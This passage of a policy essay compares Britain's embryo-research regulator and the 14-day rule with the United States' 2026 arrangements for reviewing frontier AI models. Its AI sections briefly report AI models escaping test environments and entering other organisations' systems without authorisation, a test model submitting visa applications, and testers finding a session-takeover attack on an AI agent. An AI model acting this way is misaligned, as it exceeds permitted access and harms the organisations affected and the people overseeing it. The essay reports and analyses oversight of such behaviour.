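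Then they needed a limit. They admitted that development is continuous and that no stage in it matters more than another, but they still wanted a precise line to calm public anxiety. Witnesses had proposed several:

- about day 6, when the embryo starts to attach to the womb
- days 11 to 13, when it finishes attaching, which the Medical Research Council favoured
- day 14, from the British Medical Association
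- day 17, when early neural development begins, from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists
- a few days before day 22 or 23, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, starts to close.

The last proposal came from people who reasoned that how an embryo is treated cannot matter until it can feel pain. Some of them would have allowed research until much later, when the nervous system starts to work.

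The committee based its limit on the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at around day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so the streak marks the start of an individual's development. The 14-day limit fell just before the streak appears and was close enough to the end of implantation to suit those who preferred that stage. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the limit to a 1979 report for the US health department, which never became American law.

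A limit set in days also has a practical advantage over one set by stage of development, because an inspector can check it from the laboratory's records. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's later remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

The committee based its case for a limit on evidence that people with very different beliefs nearly all wanted one, though they disagreed about where to put it. Adding up benefits and harms could not settle the matter, because many people objected to the research itself, whatever its consequences. Members therefore treated the law as the minimum for a tolerable society and left individuals free to follow stricter rules. Philosophers call this kind of argument public reasoning, since it looks for grounds that people with different creeds can share.

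### Objections from both sides

Three members would have banned the research. They agreed with their colleagues that nobody can discover when a person begins, and that people have to decide it. But they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. In their view, an egg or a sperm did not have this potential, because neither develops alone even in the best conditions. Supporters of research replied that an embryo that nobody transfers to a womb has no such potential either. This reply is rather weak, since the embryo lacks a future only because somebody decided it would.

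Four more members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Only a nine-to-seven majority therefore supported allowing both. The nine argued that a ban on creating embryos would end research on fertilisation itself, because a successful fertilisation experiment produces an embryo. They also argued that better freezing would leave fewer spare embryos to study.

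Outside the committee, the Marquess of Reading told the House of Lords that the report denied the embryo the status of a person without defining a person, according to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*. This objection is harder to answer, because someone who believes that an embryo is a person cannot accept its destruction on day 13. Parliament took a side by permitting it, however carefully the law's drafters avoided the question. The best defence is that Parliament would also have taken a side by banning it, and had to do one or the other.

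On the opposite side, some witnesses saw the early embryo as a collection of cells and any limit as a loss of useful knowledge. The philosopher Anna Smajdor suggested in December 2026 that the rule was perhaps never a moral constraint, only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept" (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*). In 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, so the rule did not restrict scientists' work. For most of the rule's history, the practical maximum was about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). In 2016, however, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Since then the rule has constrained researchers, and more of them have asked for a change.

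### From a voluntary body to an Act

The first political response to the report was a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to ban the research. The House of Commons voted for it by 238 to 66 in February 1985, but opponents used up the parliamentary time and the bill failed. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority to apply the Warnock limits straight away. They chose a lay chair, Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London. The Authority inspected IVF centres, approved their research and published guidelines, but it had no legal power to close a clinic that ignored it.

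Moe's account of agencies that their opponents helped to design fits this episode only loosely, because the scientists were trying to prevent a ban by showing Parliament that their research could be controlled. In 1989 they renamed their body the Interim Licensing Authority to hint to ministers that they wanted a permanent one. The government offered Parliament a choice between a ban and a 14-day limit. In April 1990 MPs voted without party instructions and backed research by 364 to 193.

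The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* replaced the voluntary body with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Ministers appoint all its members, for no more than three years at a time. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with human eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or directly commissioned or funded research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must have one or more of these backgrounds, so the HFEA always includes experts but they are never a majority. Eight lay and four professional members attended its May 2026 meeting, according to HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

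Most of the Act's other provisions on the HFEA were standard for British public bodies. The HFEA is legally separate from the Crown, needs Treasury consent for staff pay, excludes MPs from membership and answers to the parliamentary ombudsman. Licensing morally disputed research also had a precedent, as the Home Office had licensed and inspected experiments on live animals since 1876.

The lay majority, however, was a departure. Doctors had mostly regulated other doctors through the General Medical Council, and although a government committee on genetic engineering had included trade unionists and public-interest members from 1976, it was mainly advisory. The Warnock committee wanted mainly lay people to hold the power to refuse licences, because it did not regard the licensing body as primarily medical or scientific. The legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*,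 called the Act English law's first attempt at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable.

Ministers may have modelled the HFEA, a permanent regulator, on Warnock's temporary committee of inquiry. Six or seven of the fifteen members who served under her were experts, so the committee would have met the Act's quota.

### How it decides

The HFEA licenses fertility treatment, the storage of eggs, sperm and embryos, and research. A research licence covers one project for up to three years. Before granting one, the HFEA must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as understanding miscarriage or inherited disease, and that it needs to use embryos. The HFEA cannot allow researchers to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Anyone who does so faces up to ten years in prison.

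These judgements can be quite detailed. In May 2026 the HFEA's licence committee, chaired by Graham James, a former Anglican bishop, spent a whole meeting on research cases. It had adjourned two of them earlier to ask for more information. The minutes record him speaking about the number of eggs and embryos that some projects need.

Inspectors visit clinics and laboratories, which are expected to follow a code of practice that ministers must approve. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime, but the HFEA can take it into account when deciding whether to renew or withdraw a licence. An applicant refused a licence can appeal to a separate committee and then, on points of law, to the High Court. The HFEA's own members heard appeals until a 2008 law required outsiders to do so.

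Clinics pay most of the HFEA's costs through fees, and the government adds a grant. The HFEA charges most of these fees per treatment, so its income depends on how much work clinics do. In 2025–26 its income fell £343,000 short of budget, and it expected a deficit of £299,000. It cannot raise its fees without approval from the health department and the Treasury.

American biologists handled recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different species, differently. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume experiments that leading researchers had paused. They talked mostly about laboratory accidents and put wider ethical questions aside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic biology, had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which first met the day after the conference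 ended. The committee drafted safety guidelines, and in 1976 NIH made them a condition of its grants. This needed no new law, and NIH could relax the rules quickly when the feared accidents did not happen. But the guidelines were voluntary for companies spending their own money. That gap can be serious in embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, which leaves privately funded work outside any federal time limit.

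| | HFEA | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Act of Parliament, 1990 | NIH's control over its grants |
| Members | Lay majority and lay chair, appointed by ministers | At first almost all scientists, later also public members |
| Who pays | Mostly clinics, through fees | NIH |
| Decision rule | A fixed limit, and a test of necessity below it | Precautions in proportion to the estimated hazard |
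| Who can overrule it | Appeals committee, High Court, Parliament | The director of NIH |
| Form | New | Converted |

The HFEA counts as new because its members can refuse licences and are chosen under a rule that had no clear precedent. Montgomery had expected other regulators to copy it if it succeeded, and it became a precedent in 2004, when Parliament created a similar body for human organs and tissue. *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to that year's Human Tissue Act, requires at least half of that body's members to have no professional interest in the work it regulates.

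### Cases the Act did not foresee

The 1990 Act defined an embryo by fertilisation. In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg. An anti-abortion group argued that a cloned human embryo would fall outside the law. The High Court agreed in 2001, but higher courts ruled that Parliament had meant to cover live human embryos however scientists made them. Parliament later rewrote the definition. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* covers an egg undergoing any process that could produce an embryo, and ministers can extend the definition by regulation.

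Mitochondrial donation required changing the moral line itself. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes that children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause severe disease. Doctors in Newcastle fertilise the mother's egg, then move its nuclear DNA into a donor's fertilised egg whose nuclear DNA they have removed. The child inherits a small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter can pass on. The law did not allow doctors to place such an embryo in a womb, but since 2008 it had let ministers make an exception for this purpose with Parliament's approval.

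The HFEA organised scientific reviews and a public consultation before MPs approved the exception in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128. It then waited for another review, accepted cautious use in December 2016 and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. It also decides whether each patient may have the treatment. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients. That month the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women who had begun the procedure had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, below the level at which doctors expect disease. The children are too few and too young to establish that the method is safe in the long run, but the process worked as its designers intended, with elected politicians deciding whether anyone could use the technique and the regulator controlling how quickly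 clinics took it up.

The HFEA also survived two attempts to get rid of it. In 2005 the government planned to merge it with the tissue regulator, but dropped the plan after two years. The coalition that took office in 2010 wanted fewer public bodies and put the HFEA on a list for abolition. The Department of Health's *Consultation HFEA and HTA government response* sets out the preferred plan. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, would take over most of the HFEA's work, and a separate health research agency would take the rest.

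Most people who answered the consultation objected. In January 2013 ministers dropped the clause that would have allowed abolition and commissioned an independent review, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013). McCracken's *Report of review of HFEA and HTA* found that reducing the burden on clinics and laboratories would bring considerably more benefit than the transfer would save, and that the HFEA could make the necessary changes under existing law. The government accepted this.

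Many of the HFEA's defenders were people it regulated. They probably valued it because a licence from a mainly lay body gives researchers a good answer to critics. Their support raises the question of regulatory capture, and some evidence seems to point to it. The HFEA's minutes for May 2026 cite a 97 per cent satisfaction rate at an event for licence holders as a sign of a trusted relationship with the sector. However, its staff made 11 extra inspections in 2025–26 because of complaints, whistleblowers or other concerns.

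### Twenty-eight days or thirty

Scientists call days 14 to about 28 of development a black box, because they cannot grow embryos that long and have little other material to study. After that, they can obtain tissue from miscarriages and abortions. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in its announcement that the changes would help Britain remain a place where scientific and clinical innovation can flourish. The Warnock committee had given the regulator a different main purpose, protecting the public. But the board that made the recommendation had a lay majority and no power to put it into effect.

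On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research centre, published *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule*, the largest review of the rule since 1990. The review proposes an upper limit of 30 days, which would allow scientists to study the neural tube as it finishes closing. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would write it into the licence. An inspector could still check compliance by counting days, although the limit would vary between laboratories.

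The reasons for the limit would change more than the method of enforcing it. Warnock's committee looked for a stage in the embryo's development at which to set the limit. Greely openly bases his proposal of four or five weeks on when researchers most need embryos because other material is so hard to get. The Nuffield proposal also follows what scientists want to study, and a limit justified this way can move whenever their needs change. Thirty days is even later than the neural-tube limit of 22 or 23 days, which some witnesses proposed in 1984 as safely before an embryo could feel any pain. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist who supports the change, says embryos are still far from feeling pain at 30 days.

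The review consulted 110 members of the public. It also considered a limit of 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, but found less public support for that, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. In the same article, the American bioethicist Ben Hurlbut accepts that longer experiments would probably teach scientists a great deal, but objects that nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person consents and medicine would benefit.

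Smajdor objected that people supported a longer limit because they expected medical benefits, which they had heard about from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replied in effect that the review had deliberately sought out under-represented groups and people with experience of the treatments. Her reply mainly addresses who took part rather than what they heard.

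The three members who opposed all embryo research in 1984 warned that the limits would erode, and noted that some people already wanted to go beyond 14 days. The pressure they predicted has come, but the statutory limit has not changed in 36 years. Only Parliament can change it, and in May 2026 the HFEA's chair told her board that the government's legislative programme did not mention the reforms the HFEA had asked for.

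## The United States in 2026: reviewing AI models with existing security powers

Britain took eight years to get from the Warnock committee to an Act of Parliament establishing a licensing authority. In the summer of 2026, the American government cleared an individual AI model for release without a new law, about five weeks after disclaiming any licensing of such models. Officials relied on powers and offices that earlier governments had created for other purposes, such as intercepting foreign communications and controlling exports.

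### A testing body without a veto

American officials first tested AI models through a standards agency. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its main binding rule, based on a Korean War law called the Defense Production Act, required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The next month the department founded an AI Safety Institute inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not license products. In August 2024 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make test results public or include every frontier developer.

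President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, but the institute continued its testing. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". OpenAI reported later that year that CAISI's testers had found a way to remotely take over a user's session with its ChatGPT Agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. CAISI could not stop a release because of such flaws. A developer who disliked its findings had no decision to appeal and could ignore them.

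### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public but gave it to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that it had added another 150 organisations by early June. Criminals could use the model's skill to break into the same systems it helps banks repair, and the White House, which had promised to cut AI rules, began considering reviews of models before release.

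Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models the way the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. In May Trump withdrew a draft order much weaker than Hassett's proposal, hours before he was due to sign, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. He signed the final version on 2 June. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the revisions gave government reviewers 30 days with a model instead of 90 and added a clause stating that the order did not create mandatory licensing. This looks like the kind of bargain Moe described, in which opponents of a strong regulator secure limits in its founding document.

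The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, assesses a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model passes a threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
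2. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early.

J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, shows in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Many press reports mistakenly described them as a review before public release. The order has no criteria for choosing those partners and no provision on how long they keep the model to themselves or when anyone else may have it. Releasing a model to trusted partners first closely resembles what Anthropic was already doing with Mythos, so the government may have copied this part from a company it was going to review.

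Officials use the benchmark to decide which models to examine, but the order contains no rule for what they should do if an examination goes badly. It also gives the decisive role to an intelligence agency, the NSA, although the government already had a specialised AI testing body, CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. The secrecy that Weber expected of officials is a formal part of the process. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company that cannot see the benchmark would find it hard to argue that the NSA had misapplied it.

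Formally, no company needed a right of appeal, because taking part was voluntary. The order also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable in court. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalties for staying out, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal help with cybersecurity or becoming a trusted partner. The developers did not object publicly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

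It also did not come with new money. The Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had not specifically requested funds for this.

### A letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal charges in his letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. This follows a long-standing principle of American export law, under which showing controlled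 technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it even if both people are in the United States. But a company that sells to the general public cannot easily check each customer's nationality. Anthropic suspended access to both models for everyone, including Americans.

The power that Lutnick used exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from adversaries. The Biden administration tried to extend it to AI in January 2025 with a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run a copy.) Trump's officials dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Lutnick's letter went further in one respect, because it covered people who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls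 "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic obeyed the directive but said that the rationale was wrong. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models returned the next day.

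Anthropic would have had few ways to appeal. The export regulations let a company ask an under secretary of commerce to reconsider, but here he would have had to overrule his own boss. Court review is also limited, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such orders, exempts them from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but such cases are slow, and this ban lasted 18 days.

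### A limited preview and an unpublished framework

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had given the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

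Officials made their request about GPT-5.6 without publicly invoking any particular legal power, and OpenAI agreed. This left even less to appeal than the letter to Anthropic had, because a court can review an order but can do little about a request that a company chose to grant.

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but has described the contents only in general terms. The framework apparently covers models whose code the developer keeps private. If so, it leaves out models that anyone can download, even though nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous.

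On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants to see the framework, the legal authority for it and the list of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The 1966 Act gives the public a right to government documents, with exceptions including classified material. Winning the lawsuit could reveal the rules, but it would not let anyone challenge a decision made under them. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about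 the framework.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models that reached beyond their test environments. The government's next step addressed the companies' own controls and relied on promises.

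On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft, which also builds frontier models, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that they promised:

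- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all their reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but the accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by the news site Axios, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

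The accord's four layers copy the structure large American companies use to check their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. Companies have these partly because Congress tightened the rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The accord leaves out most of what makes the structure effective. It has no counterpart to the common standards financial auditors follow, the public board that inspects their work, the opinions investors can read, or the possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

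On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders all kept their existing jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). The force also includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force*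 (Ruberry, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

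*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director would oversee the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but did not publicly specify a penalty.

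The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
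| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report from the news site Semafor that describes the meeting as adding "heft" to a nonbinding accord. It probably did, since a missed date is easier to notice than a neglected principle. But almost every deadline is for a structure or an activity, the kind of goal that Meyer and Rowan expected from organisations whose results outsiders cannot judge. A company could meet them all while its models continued to break into other people's computers. The dates are also oddly ordered, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

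Ferguson's position suggests one way that companies' safety pledges, which remain voluntary, could become binding. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a broken safety pledge the same way, and the company could then defend itself in court.

### Where the power to refuse lies

| | CAISI | Review under the June order | Export controls on Anthropic | Super Intelligence Force |
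|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A Commerce Department decision, and agreements with companies | An executive order and the companies' consent | Export law, applied by letter | The president's announcement and a charter |
| Staff | Technical specialists at a standards agency | NSA, Treasury, cybersecurity and White House officials | Commerce officials | Heads of existing agencies |
| Who pays | Congress | Existing agency budgets | Congress | Existing agency budgets, while companies pay their own auditors |
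| Decision rule | Measure capabilities and report them | A secret threshold for review, and no published test for release | Protect national security | None published |
| Who can overrule it | Companies can ignore its findings | The president; courts have little to review | The department, the president, Congress and, on narrow grounds, the courts | The president |
| Form | Layered | Layered | Converted | Layered |

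Of these four arrangements, only the export controls let the government keep a model off the market against its developer's wishes, so the American system as a whole counts as converted. Mahoney and Thelen expected conversion where rules are loosely worded and defenders of the old use are weak. Export law fits this fairly well, because "national security" is a broad phrase and few people had reason to insist that the law apply only to its traditional subjects.

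### Is it licensing?

Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single one created it. The government sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone else. In his view, the programme is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Since February, officials had been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

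The delayed release of GPT-5.6 supports Conner. OpenAI had a finished product and wanted to sell it widely, but waited twelve days until officials agreed. His explanation for why it waited is weaker. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, which is very likely, but OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate. It was publicly asking for mandatory evaluations at the time, and it sells to the government. One delayed release is not enough to tell whether the company acted out of fear or self-interest. Two companies' experience in a single summer is also too little evidence that every developer now needs permission.

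He also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. This is fair politically but less clear legally. The licensing clause states only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory system. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those. The licensing clause therefore did not rule out the government blocking a model, although companies could easily have read it as a promise not to.

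If this is licensing, it serves applicants poorly. The HFEA gives its applicants published criteria and a route of appeal that ends in the High Court, while a developer in the United States has neither. Conner wants to keep some executive power to restrict a dangerous model, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress make the power temporary and attach mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Without these, he suggests, a president could secretly give one political party early access to the best models before an election. The example is hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent it.

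### The chokepoint argument

Heath is more interested in who gains from the system than in whether it counts as licensing. He borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use it to describe a state's power to cut others off from an economic or information network by controlling a central point in it. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs this way at home too, controlling access to money, goods or information to reward allies, punish opponents and set rules. He calls the result the "Chokepoint State".

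On his reading, the June order creates such a point. The NSA designates a model by a secret procedure, and officials and developers can then confine it to trusted partners for as long as they like. The leading companies, which have spent enormous sums and fear competitors, accept this because it protects them and because the government lends them legitimacy by calling them trusted partners. The order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. Heath cites a law firm that was already advising companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

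This differs from ordinary capture because, in Heath's account, the White House also gains power, and companies that depend on its goodwill have to keep earning it. He contrasts the order with export controls, which the government backs with criminal penalties. Much of that contrast disappeared with the letter to Anthropic, within ten days of the order.

The events of June and July fit Heath's claims about executive power better than his claims about protected insiders. Anthropic was as much an insider as any AI company, and banks and technology companies were already using one of its models, but the government still took its best products off the market. OpenAI lost twelve days of sales. Heath feared the restrictions might last indefinitely, but neither did. A smaller developer that could not get clearance would support his account of the industry's gains, as would a model that stayed with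 trusted partners long after its rivals had caught up. Outsiders would have trouble finding either case because the framework and the list of participants are unpublished. Heath allows that the order may come to nothing, and he does not think these techniques began with Trump.

### The government's case

Officials faced a real danger and had little time. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Congress had not given any agency the power to review such a model, though its members have since introduced several bills. Heath concedes that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without authority from Congress or an existing statute, and he expects courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. A voluntary process was therefore close to the most an executive order could achieve. If officials had waited for a statute, several generations of models would have been released without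 any review.

A light process may also suit the technology. Unlike a drug, a model changes after review, because its behaviour depends on later training, the tools connected to it and how people use it. Officials certifying a model as safe would be guessing about much of this. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes this point but considers hacking an exception, because testers can observe fairly objectively whether a model finds and exploits a flaw. The article therefore praises the order's benchmark as a sound basis for regulation. However, a high score, which shows that a model is capable, does not show whether the public would be safer without the model. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws before attackers do, so someone still has to weigh defensive use against the risk of attacks.

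The same article criticizes the order for being voluntary, since a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that does not want to take part. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about gaps in coverage, but accepts that early access could help officials find dangers sooner. The objection to a voluntary system needs some revision because the government showed on 12 June that it could bind an unwilling American company within a day. But it has far less power over a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

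Urgency justifies the June letter better than it justifies what followed. An official who believes a model on sale today can hack into hospitals has a good reason to use whatever power is available and explain later. By August the emergency had passed and the agencies had written their rules down. Parts of these rules may have to stay secret, because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers. Publishing the legal basis of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and how a company could contest a refusal seems less likely to help them.

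## Proposals for a permanent American AI regulator

The model reviews of summer 2026 had no dedicated statute, and few of the people involved wanted to keep them in that form. Between June and December, AI companies, officials, lawyers and members of Congress proposed permanent replacements, nearly all adapted from existing American institutions. For example, stockbrokers fund a private body that regulates them under a federal agency's supervision. Aircraft makers need a federal agency's certificate before airlines may fly their planes. Companies listed on a stock exchange must hire private auditors, whom a separate board inspects.

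### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A few years ago, the obvious way to keep such a regulator out of politics would have been an independent commission. Its members would have served fixed terms, and the president could have dismissed them early only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, saying her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Three months later he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for the president. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervises AI will follow the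 party in power.

A commission would still have some uses, since its members would have to vote and give reasons, and courts could strike down poorly reasoned decisions. But a president who dislikes a vote can now replace the majority, and the members know this when they vote. Thomas, a lawyer who has worked in the White House budget office, therefore wants a private board whose members the president could neither appoint nor dismiss, an idea he takes from the regulator of American stockbrokers.

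### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Congress first allowed brokers' associations to do this in 1938, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

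Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join FINRA. It tests brokers before they may sell securities, inspects firms' books, and fines or expels those that break its rules. It sends drafts of new rules to the SEC, which asks for public comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

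FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and three of those seven seats are for small firms.

FINRA's record is mixed at best. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG works for law firms in securities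 disputes, so it has some interest in finding lax enforcement, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none. The SEC supervised FINRA throughout, which makes it harder to believe that a supervisor will reliably correct a lenient self-regulator.

### The plans of summer 2026

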